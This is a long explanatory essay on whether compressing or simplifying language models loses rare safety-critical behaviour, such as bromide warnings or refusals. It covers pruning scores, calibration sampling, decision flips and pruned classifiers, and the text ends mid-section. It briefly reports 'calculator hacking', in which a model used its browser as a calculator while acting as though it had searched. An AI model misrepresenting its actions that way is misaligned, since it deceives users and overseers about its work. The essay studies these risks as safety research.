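# Does compressing a model to a core mechanism lose rare but safety-critical behaviour?

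## What is the worry about reducing a model to its core?

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller, or reduces the computation needed to run it, while keeping its behaviour close to the original's. Interpretability researchers instead simplify the description of a network, looking for a few parts, or a short explanation, that account for what it does. Both depend on finding a *core mechanism*, a small part or simplified description of a model that reproduces most of its behaviour on some set of inputs. The worry is that the behaviour it doesn't reproduce may include rare behaviour that matters for safety.

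A chatbot that answers questions about cooking, code and homework might very rarely be asked whether sodium bromide can replace table salt. The right answer includes a warning, because regular doses of bromide cause bromism, a poisoning that can bring on hallucinations. The original model might give this warning, while a smaller version released later could handle cooking, code and homework just as well but treat bromide as an ordinary salt and omit the warning.

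The hazard is real, although the smaller version is invented. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes a medical case report on a man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting the chatbot. He arrived at an emergency room hallucinating and convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The coverage does not link the episode to compression. A warning against such a swap is an example of *rare safety-critical behaviour*, which is behaviour that a model should show, or avoid, on a small share of inputs where an error does serious harm. The term also covers some refusals, in which a model declines a request, and failures that appear on few inputs.

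### How a model gets smaller

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared the three common ways to shrink this file, all on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The uncompressed model scored 61.38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

*Pruning* sets some of a model's weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. The method Wanda, for example, ranks each weight by its size times the strength of the signal reaching it, and zeroes the lowest-ranked ones. It measures those signals on a sample of text, the *calibration data*, so the choice of sample affects which weights are kept. The share of weights at zero is the model's *sparsity*. At 50% sparsity, the Wanda-pruned model scored 40.59% on MMLU, low enough to make the damage obvious. The worry is mostly about lighter pruning, where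 damage is harder to notice.

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so a weight of 0.317 might become 0.3. AWQ, a four-bit method, shrank the Llama file from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes, and the model then scored 61.22% on MMLU.

*Distillation* trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher gives "salt" a 70% chance of being the next word and "sugar" 20%, training pushes the student towards the same probabilities. Von Rad and colleagues tested a student with half the teacher's layers, which scored 60.87% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 29.95%, while the original model scored 76.80%. So a finding of "little change in average accuracy" can depend a good deal on which benchmarks are averaged.

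Interpretability researchers leave the model file unchanged and simplify the description of how the model works. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. One example is a handful of components that copy a person's name from earlier in a sentence into the next word. Researchers look for circuits largely by *ablation*, replacing a component's output with a neutral or unrelated value to see what depends on it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. For the bromide question, those features might represent chemistry, food and substitution, with or without one for poison.

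*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the full model does. If a circuit running on its own picks the same next word as the full model on 95 of 100 prompts, it is 95% faithful by that measure. The score applies only to those prompts, and much of the later argument depends on that limit. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) breaks the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, and treats the search for a good one as a constrained optimisation problem. Raising faithfulness can add complexity, and an explanation that covered every odd prompt might be nearly as complex as the model.

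### Replaced, edited and explained models

These reductions carry at least three risks, which people often discuss as if they were one. Evidence about one risk may be of very little use in assessing another.

When a compressed model replaces the original, users get different behaviour, and Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, show how ordinary checks can miss the change. They compressed three models of seven to eight billion weights by low-rank truncation, which replaces each table of weights with a simpler one that keeps its strongest patterns. Then they gave each model two written procedures and asked it to list the steps of one. The compressed Mistral-7B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only 6.9% above the original's, well inside the 15% that they describe as the standard limit. But it inserted about 1.7 more steps per query that did not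 belong to the procedure than the original did. Pruning that raised perplexity by 17.6% produced no such increase, and on Llama-3.1-8B the perplexity limit did catch the faulty build. These results are evidence that ordinary checks can miss a broken behaviour, but they don't yet show that rare behaviours break first, because the invented steps were frequent.

An *edited* model keeps nearly all of its weights. A developer identifies a small set of parts that seem to control a behaviour and changes those, which can affect other behaviours that the developer did not check. Suppose the developer wants to reduce over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, and finds the parts responsible by comparing ordinary questions that the model wrongly declines with ones that it answers. Turning those parts down might also remove the bromide warning, which the comparison did not include. The developer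 might also protect only the parts labelled as safety-related when other parts contribute to safe behaviour too. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced refusals to particular components in a model that handles images and text, then disabled the "safety-critical" ones and found that refusal did not depend on them alone.

An *explained* model runs exactly as it did before, so it will miss or catch the bromide question just as it would have, but the explanation changes how much people trust it. A reviewer might learn that refusals pass through a certain circuit, confirm this on a thousand typical harmful requests, and approve a release on that basis. Such an account can be incomplete for known reasons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an analysis can find a real causal pathway without finding the others that contribute, and most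 methods for discovering circuits trace the computation behind a single token (a word or piece of a word). A dangerous answer usually contains hundreds of tokens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty of telling an accurate explanation from a story that people have imposed on the network.

If someone deployed a circuit in place of the full model, whatever the circuit missed could cause failures for users as well as gaps in our understanding. But as long as the full model is still in use, a circuit's failure on unusual prompts does not show that the model fails on them too.

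### What "rare" means

"Rare" hides a similar confusion. For any input *x*, let *p(x)* be the probability that a sampled answer shows some behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Write *P(x)* for the share of traffic that consists of *x*. The behaviour's overall rate in use is then

rate = Σₓ P(x) · p(x),

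and there are two quite different ways for that sum to be small.

One is that the *inputs* are rare. The model may show the behaviour nearly every time it gets the right input, but it hardly ever gets that input. The bromide question is an example, and so are conversations with people in crisis. These conversations are a small share of ChatGPT's use, but they involve a lot of people because its user base is very large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of the people who use it in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

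The other is that the *outputs* are rare on ordinary inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and reports it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. The danger is that compression could change the odds of such outputs. If the chance of a harmful reply to some everyday prompt rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a tester who sampled one answer per prompt would very likely see no difference. Measuring such odds takes special methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, which can measure a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

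Other behaviour, including most refusals, is common on a test set but rare in use. Safety tests deliberately concentrate difficult cases. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment on 21.0% of the prompts in a test built from earlier failures, but in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in real use, a rate about 330 times lower. Refusal tests are built the same way. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, studied quantized models with a danger set of 313 prompts, all of them forbidden requests, so refusing is the normal response on that set.

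This matters for interpreting almost any experiment on compression and safety. The refusal rate on the 313 prompts can't show whether a compressed model kept the bromide warning. If the model refuses much less, it has lost something important, but the loss is broad and a standard test found it. If it refuses just as often, it may still have lost its response to a hazard that none of the prompts mentions. Prosvirnin and colleagues add that the text of a reply does not reveal whether a model still registers the danger internally and complies anyway, or no longer registers it at all.

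### The argument that edge cases get lost

The best-known short statement of the worry comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 15 May 2025. They criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models into specific neurons and circuits. Their argument begins with size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They think such a short explanation is unlikely to capture the model. If it could, they say, the model might never have needed to be so large, and engineers might be able to make it orders of magnitude more efficient.

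Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that identifying a model's core features can compress it a great deal, but they argue that this loses the long tail of cases where the decision is not obvious (the *tail* is the rare cases in a distribution and the *head* the common ones). Much of a model's complexity handles situations for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's observation that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and so to overlook exceptions.

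The last step of the argument is that risks often arise in edge cases, so an interpretation that cannot anticipate those cases is of little use for safety, which is what people wanted it for. The examples offered are two findings that held only in part. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern of sentences until researchers tried a different dataset. In DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, a group of components that appeared to perform a task did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

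The essay switches between two of the cases above without marking the change. "Compression means losing edge cases" reads as a claim about smaller models, but the sentences after it are about interpretations. The two reductions also differ greatly in size. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte is a factor of a billion, while four-bit quantization shrank the Llama file by a factor of less than three. An argument from size that looks strong against the paragraph may therefore have little force against the quantized model. The alternative favoured in the essay, representation engineering, finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. If such a pattern can be reduced to a single direction in the model's activity, it is also a core mechanism, and the same question about edge cases applies.

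The argument rests on several premises that evidence could support or undermine:

1. **Reduction takes the tail before the head.** Researchers can compare losses on common and uncommon cases directly, as they have with pruned image classifiers, which lose some classes more than others, and with short factual answers, where Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that rare answers go first.
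2. **Safety-critical behaviour belongs to the fragile part of the tail.** This does not follow from the first premise. Developers train refusals on purpose and at length, so a refusal can be rare in use and still sit very firmly in the weights. An obscure chemical hazard may have had no such training.
3. **The usual checks miss the loss.** If a drop in average accuracy or a rise in perplexity reliably came before any loss of rare behaviour, developers would have their warning in time.
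4. **Parts found on common inputs do not account for uncommon ones.** The test is to run a circuit or a feature dictionary on inputs unlike those it came from and compare the result with the full model. An editor who relies on such parts needs the answer as much as an interpreter does.
5. **No explanation short enough to use covers the edge cases.** This is the most ambitious premise. A safety case may not need an account of the whole model, only of how it declines dangerous requests, and a short account of that one thing that held up on strange inputs would count against the premise.
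6. **Harm concentrates in edge cases.** Records of real incidents bear on this, provided that they separate unusual inputs from unlucky outputs on everyday ones.

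## Why can average accuracy hold while rare behaviour disappears?

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, and ten of them require the model to recognise a hazard, like the bromide in the question about table salt. The original model gets 9,010 prompts right, including those ten, and scores 90.1%. A compressed version that fails all ten but matches the original everywhere else scores 90.0%. If it also answers ten trivia questions that the original got wrong, it scores 90.1%, the same as the original.

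Even on a good test, average accuracy can hold while a rare behaviour disappears, because the average gives every prompt equal weight. Ten prompts in 10,000 can change it by at most 0.1 points, while drawing a different 10,000 prompts of the same kind would typically change it by about 0.3 points. But the average would hide the loss of ten trivia answers just as well, so this arithmetic gives no reason to expect compression to remove safety-critical behaviour in particular. Whether it does depends on how compression methods choose what to remove and which of the model's decisions are easiest to change.

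### Changes that cancel out

A *flip* is an answer or token choice that differs between the original and the compressed model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of compression damage and compared six ways of quantizing language models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most two points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by a further 43% on MMLU.

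Average accuracy can hold after compression because about as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. This happens even though, on a four-choice question, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain that wrong answers change more often because they tend to have a smaller *margin*, the gap between a model's scores for its first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama2-70b had an average margin of 0.758 (in probability) when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One four-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If a model like this starts with 60 right answers in every 100, it loses 3.0 of them. It also changes 5.3 of its wrong answers, and a third of those, about 1.8, become right. Accuracy falls by only about 1.2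 points, although nearly five answers in 100 have switched between right and wrong.

Flips appear almost everywhere in published results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original. The typical share of items that flipped was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

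Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, give an exact formula for the cancellation. On a test of N prompts, let V be the number whose correctness changes and f the fraction of those changes that are improvements. Then

compressed score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

In the hazard example, V is 20 and f is one half, so the second term is zero. The result would be the same if V were 2,000.

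These counts show that many answers can change while average accuracy stays stable. Because they come from ordinary benchmarks, they don't show that the lost answers were rare or safety-critical. The losses would fall mainly on rare behaviour only if compression affected it differently from common behaviour.

### How pruning scores discount rare features

Most pruning methods, like Wanda, rank weights by a score, and the choice of score matters. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compares six scores with the rest of the procedure held fixed. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stayed between 38.0% and 40.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, ranged from 25.9% to 58.2%.

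The simplest score is the weight's size, |w|, and it needs no data. A second common score multiplies the weight by a gradient:

|w × ∂L/∂w|.

Here L is the loss, the model's prediction error averaged over some data, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight w to zero should therefore change the loss by roughly the product of w and ∂L/∂w. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses this score, under the name SNIP, on medical image classifiers.

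Wanda avoids computing gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight that connects input j to output i as

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖₂,

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the calibration tokens. Their reason is that a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, and a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes only 1, but magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1.

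If a feature is active on a share p of the N calibration tokens, with strength a when active and zero otherwise, its sum of squares is pNa² and its norm is a√(pN). A feature that is always active at the same strength has norm a√N. Wanda's score for a weight that multiplies the rarer feature is therefore √p times its score for a weight of equal magnitude that multiplies the always-active feature.

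Rarity lowers the gradient score more than it lowers Wanda's. On a token where the input is zero, changing the weight has no effect, so the gradient is zero. If the gradient averages g over the tokens where the feature is active, it averages pg over all tokens, so the score is multiplied by p. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the Wanda score is 100 times smaller than if the feature were always active, and the averaged gradient is 10,000 times smaller. To match the score of an always-active feature, the weight would have to be larger by the same factor, or the feature that much stronger when it appears.

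SparseGPT, another common pruning method, uses a more complicated score that accounts for how inputs vary together. Sun and colleagues show that without those interactions and a small stabilising term, this score is the square of Wanda's, so it ranks the weights in the same order and applies the same discount.

The derivation assumes that each feature has its own input, which is rarely true in a language model. Many features share each input, so a rare feature's weights may score highly because common features use the same inputs, or poorly for reasons unrelated to the rare feature. Wanda also compares weights only with others that feed the same output. At 50% sparsity every output keeps half its weights, however seldom that output matters, so a rare hazard detector built from common inputs is pruned no more heavily than any other output. The formulas do favour common features, but they don't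 show how much behaviour a real model loses as a result.

The discount is easier to see when a method removes whole components. A mixture-of-experts model splits its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes several ways to score an expert. One counts the tokens sent to it, and another adds up the size of its output over those tokens. Both totals scale with how often the expert is used. Two newer scores, REAP and MAN, average over only the tokens sent to the expert, which removes the discount.

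| What the method scores | How it uses the data | Score at one token in 10,000, relative to constant use |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, by magnitude | Not at all | 1 |
| Weight, by Wanda | Norm of the input over all tokens | 1/100 |
| Weight, by averaged gradient | Mean over all tokens | 1/10,000 |
| Expert, by frequency | Count of tokens that use it | 1/10,000 |
| Expert, by MAN | Mean output size over tokens that use it | 1 |

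So the discount is a design choice that engineers can reverse. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that gives extra weight to tokens routed through rarely used experts, to keep specialised behaviour that appears too little in the calibration data.

There is also evidence that seldom-used experts contribute to performance. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only the most-used 75% of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced its performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. This shows that usage can be a poor guide to importance, but the loss wasn't hidden, since it appeared in an ordinary benchmark score.

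### What the calibration sample leaves out

Sun and colleagues calibrated Wanda on 128 windows of text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Suppose some behaviour comes into play in one window per thousand. A random window lacks it with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 128 windows lack it is

0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.88.

In 88% of runs, then, a feature that serves only this behaviour has an input norm of zero, so Wanda gives its weights the lowest possible score. In the other 12%, the behaviour makes up at least one window in 128, nearly eight times its true share, and Wanda overvalues it. These errors would average out over many runs, but a developer usually releases one model compressed with one sample. A sample would need about 3,000 windows to have a 95% chance of including the behaviour at least once.

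Calibration samples do miss parts of real models. *HodgeCover* (2026) both removes and merges experts. When it merges them, it weights each one by how often the calibration text used it. In some layers of Qwen models, no calibration token reached certain experts. Merging two of these would have meant dividing zero by zero, so the code needed a special rule.

Average results give developers little reason to use more calibration text. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) found that its pruning methods performed stably with 32 calibration samples, and that 64 or 128 brought no consistent benefit. That conclusion is sensible for average performance, but a sample of 32 has a 97% chance of missing behaviour that appears in one window per thousand.

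The random draw of calibration text can also affect results on common tasks. Singh compared two four-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, giving both the same calibration text each time. Changing only the random draw of that text reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two methods' average scores differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one method produced a correct answer and the other did not.

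### Do real models lose rare features first?

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) found a similar effect of averaging inside a working model. It measured *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in some direction. A memorised passage has directions of very high curvature, because a slight change to the weights can spoil the recitation. But these directions differ between passages, so each looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. A method that keeps only the directions with the highest average curvature will therefore discard them.

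When Merullo and colleagues did this to OLMo-2 7B, the model reproduced far less of its training data, as intended. It also got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, while its logical reasoning stayed about as good and sometimes improved. This fits the idea that averaging gives little weight to whatever is specific to a few inputs. But arithmetic is not a rare behaviour, so what is lost may depend on how specialised a mechanism is, and frequency may only be a rough guide to that.

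Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found by contrast that rare features can survive pruning better than frequent ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on three models of one to two billion weights, before and after pruning, and checked which features had a close match in the pruned model's dictionary. In Gemma 3 1B, after magnitude pruning at 30% sparsity, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. With Wanda at the same sparsity, 85.2% and 35.1% did. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many other features share, so almost any pruning disturbs them, while rare features use weights of their own.

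This is the most direct evidence against the rarity discount, but it may be weaker than it looks. A match shows that a feature points in a similar direction in both dictionaries, not that it still affects the model's output in the same way. When Borobia and colleagues ablated matched and unmatched features, the output changed by almost the same amount. Also, fewer than 4% of features matched between two dictionaries trained on the *same* model from different random starting points, compared with 50–80% between dictionaries for the original and the lightly pruned model. That gap is so large that the dictionaries for the original and pruned models may have started from the same random numbers. If so, features that seldom fire would have moved little from their shared starting point during training, and would match whatever pruning had done. Firing rates were also measured on only 300,000 tokens,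 so "rare" can't mean anything like one token in a million.

### Close calls and random noise

Compression may lose rare behaviour because it slightly shifts all of a model's decisions, which changes the close ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) supports this explanation, which is simpler than the earlier ones based on what a method removes.

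At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The margin is the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities. Compression shifts this difference a little, and the second token overtakes the first if the shift favours it and is larger than the margin. If the shifts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, a first choice that is 1.1 times as probable as the second is overtaken about 42% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% if the first choice is 2.7 times as probable, and to about one in a billion if it is 20 times as probable. This calculation does not depend on how often the model faces the choice.

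For small shifts, the share of decisions that flip is roughly

½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of the shift).

The half is there because only shifts towards the boundary can flip a decision. Doubling the shift doubles the number of flips.

Developers more often report *KL divergence*, which measures how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. For original probabilities p and compressed probabilities q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. *Total variation* is half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains total variation as the fraction of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

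Suppose the original model gives "salt" 70%, "sugar" 20% and everything else 10%, and compression moves ten percentage points from "salt" to "sugar". Total variation is 0.10 and KL is 0.027. If compression moves twenty points instead, total variation doubles to 0.20, but KL nearly quadruples to 0.097. For small changes, KL grows as the square of the shift because it is at its minimum when nothing has moved. Flips grow in proportion to the shift, so they should be proportional to total variation and to the square root of KL.

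Felicio tested this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, made with nine kinds of change, including quantization, pruning, layer removal and random noise. Across five sets of text, the flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. The flip rate divided by the square root of KL varied fourfold between models and texts. KL in effect squares the shifts before averaging them, so it is higher on a text where a few tokens move a lot than on one where many tokens move slightly, even if the number of flips is the same. Felicio also compared pairs of copies, measured on different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL ranked the pair in the wrong order in 10.8% of cases, and total variation did so in 1.3%.

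These flips are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Felicio counts changes in the most probable next token, while Dutta and colleagues count answers that change between right and wrong. Qamar and colleagues report that a four-bit model, Teuken-7B, lost 0.2 points of accuracy on a test of physical common sense, while 4.84% of its answers flipped and total variation reached 0.560. This doesn't contradict the ratio of 1.05, because they measure total variation over every possible next token after the prompt but count flips in the choice between complete answers.

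Ordinary compression closely resembled random noise. Among close calls, the share of shifts that narrowed the margin had a median of 50.4%, about what chance would produce. The shifts were also no better aimed at the boundary between the top two choices than random noise was. If compression works like this in general, it flips decisions with narrow margins and leaves those with wide margins alone, however rare the behaviour. A warning that the original model gives with near certainty should then survive, even if users need it only once a year.

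That seriously challenges the idea that compression selectively removes the tail, but doesn't refute it. Felicio measured ordinary text such as arithmetic problems, exam questions and encyclopaedia articles. If compression affected only one token in 10,000, the median would hardly change. Total variation and KL are averages too, so they dilute rare changes, as in the example of the ten prompts. If a compressed model completely reversed its choice on one token in 10,000, average total variation would rise by at most 0.0001.

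Models with similar flip rates can also differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning had lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda had raised it by 4.8. Nikolić and colleagues found a related problem in 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model. Across all 28, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 versions closest to the original the correlation was zero. In that group, KL still tracked how many answers changed, but not whether the changes were for the better. Developers are most likely to be choosing between these near-original versions.

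### Three causes that predict different losses

A rare behaviour could disappear because the data guiding compression contain too little of it (*rarity in the objective*). If so, adding examples to the calibration data, or giving them more weight, should bring the behaviour back. Methods that use no data, such as magnitude pruning, should not damage it more than other behaviours, and even a behaviour that the original model shows with great confidence could be lost. Felicio's results give this explanation some support at the level of a whole subject. Calibrating four methods on Python files instead of encyclopaedia text reduced their KL on Python tasks by a median of 28%. By the square-root rule, that would mean about 15% fewer flips, a useful reduction that still leaves most of the damage.

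If *thin margins* are the cause instead, the losses should be predictable from the original model alone, because the prompts at risk would be those where its choice was already close. Random noise should do about as much harm as a real compression method that disturbs the model by the same amount, and common decisions with equally thin margins should flip as often as rare ones. Extra calibration examples would help only to the extent that they reduced this disturbance. On this account, if a compressed model lost refusals while its general quality held steady, many of those refusals would have been close calls in the original model.

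The remaining possibility is *little redundancy*. A model may have many routes to a common behaviour but only one to a rare one, which is one suggested reason why pruned classifiers lose rare diseases. Random pruning would then be enough to cause the loss, even without a biased score. The behaviour might vanish suddenly as sparsity rises, and it might survive one random selection of weights but not another. A wide margin would offer little protection, because cutting the only route is a large change. Eight-bit quantization should be much safer than pruning, since it leaves every route in place.

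A behaviour with few training examples may have thin margins, few routes and little presence in the calibration data, so finding that rare behaviours disappear first would not show which of these causes was responsible. To separate them, an experimenter could choose common and rare behaviours with equal margins in the original model, then apply Wanda, magnitude pruning and plain noise to that model, each adjusted to give the same total variation. If the rare behaviours did worse only under Wanda, the calibration data would be the most likely cause, and a developer could fix the problem by changing the data.

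## Which images do pruned classifiers get wrong?

Image classifiers are good for testing whether compression loses rare cases before common ones, because every test image has a label and researchers can count how often each class appeared in training. Pruned networks were known to keep nearly all their accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) began this line of work in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by asking whether the small loss fell evenly across the test images or mostly on a few.

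In their largest experiment, Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Even unpruned networks disagree about many photographs if they are trained from different random starting points, so the team trained 30 networks for every setting and compared whole groups. Their pruning method gradually removed the smallest weights during training, and a removed weight could be restored later.

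To find which classes pruning affected, the researchers subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, so that a general decline would not count. They then compared these differences between the 30 pruned and 30 unpruned networks using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different averages. A class counted as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or lower.

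An image is a *pruning identified exemplar* if the pruned networks' most frequent label for it differs from the unpruned networks' most frequent label, regardless of which label is correct. Suppose 16 of the unpruned networks label a photograph "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", while 14 of the pruned networks label it "canoe" and 16 label it "paddle". The photograph is an exemplar, even though only two votes have changed.

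| Compression | Top-1 accuracy | Affected classes | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which a network's first choice is right) fell by about four points. Accuracy on more than six in ten classes shifted relative to the average, and one image in ten became an exemplar. The classes that lost ground lost far more, on average, than the others gained. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning "cannibalizes" a small subset of classes to preserve overall accuracy.

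### How much of this is chance?

If pruning had no effect on any class, 1,000 tests at a threshold of 0.05 would still flag about 50 classes. With 30% of the weights pruned, the tests flagged 68, which is hardly more.

The 16-bit networks serve as a control for the exemplar counts. Rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16 barely changed accuracy, yet it seemed to produce 2,019 exemplars. Hooker and colleagues trained separate networks for each compression method, so most of these disagreements probably came from the randomness of training, which puts the noise level at around 2,000 images. Pruning 30% of the weights produced fewer exemplars than rounding did, and pruning 50% produced only 174 more. The evidence that pruning harms particular images starts at 70% sparsity, and even at 90% the total probably includes about 2,000 exemplars that would have appeared without pruning.

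Chance cannot explain 637 affected classes. But with 30 networks in each group, the test can detect quite small shifts, so this count is a poor measure of how badly any class was affected. The effect also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, an easier image set with only ten classes, the test flagged no classes at 70% sparsity and two at 90%.

Many of the exemplars were hard even for unpruned networks, as we would expect if the networks' margins on these images were thin. Unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of the exemplars found at 90% sparsity correctly, compared with 81.20% of the other images. On a third dataset, where the networks classified celebrities as blond or not, unpruned networks scored 50.41% on the exemplars, about the same as random guessing.

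Some of the labels used to score the networks were also doubtful. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet photographs, without telling them which were exemplars. The volunteers found a wrong or inadequate label on 20.05% of exemplars and 8.90% of other images. They found several objects in 59.15% of exemplars and 39.53% of other images. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other may be marked wrong even though it has not become any worse at recognising objects.

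But some difficult images can't be dismissed this way. The volunteers judged that 43.55% of exemplars, but only 8.9% of other images, required a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab. Telling an edible mushroom from a poisonous one requires the same kind of choice.

A rough calculation suggests that, even after allowing for noise, heavy pruning changes the answer on images that unpruned networks could often classify. At 30% sparsity, where nearly all the exemplars are probably noise, unpruned networks got 26.21% of them right. If 1,819 of the 5,136 exemplars at 90% sparsity are similar noise, the unpruned networks must have been right on about 47% of the other 3,300.

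The experiment is good evidence that heavy pruning hurts some classes and some difficult images more than others. But it can't show that rare classes suffer most, because most ImageNet classes have about the same number of training images.

Hooker and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds artificial noise, blur or fog to ImageNet photographs. These images are closer than clean photographs are to the conditions in which a hazard detector might fail. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 56.21% to 50.36% in fog, and from 42.23% to 25.29% with impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture. At 70% sparsity, the loss in fog was 1.75 points, about the same as the 1.66 points lost on clean photographs.

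Milder pruning may therefore add little fragility. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) found no harm to accuracy on corrupted images. However, quantization can also do hidden harm. In *Recti-Q* (2026), four-bit weights made a negligible difference on ImageNet's ordinary test images but lowered one network's accuracy on sketches by more than four points.

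### Do rare diseases disappear first?

Medical images allow a more direct test, because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on each of two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. Some findings had fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. The researchers then removed the smallest weights from each network, in steps of five percentage points up to 95%, without retraining.

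*Average precision* measures how well the network's scores for a disease rank the test X-rays of patients who have it above the rest. Averaged over all diseases, it did not drop significantly until 65% sparsity on one collection of X-rays and 60% on the other.

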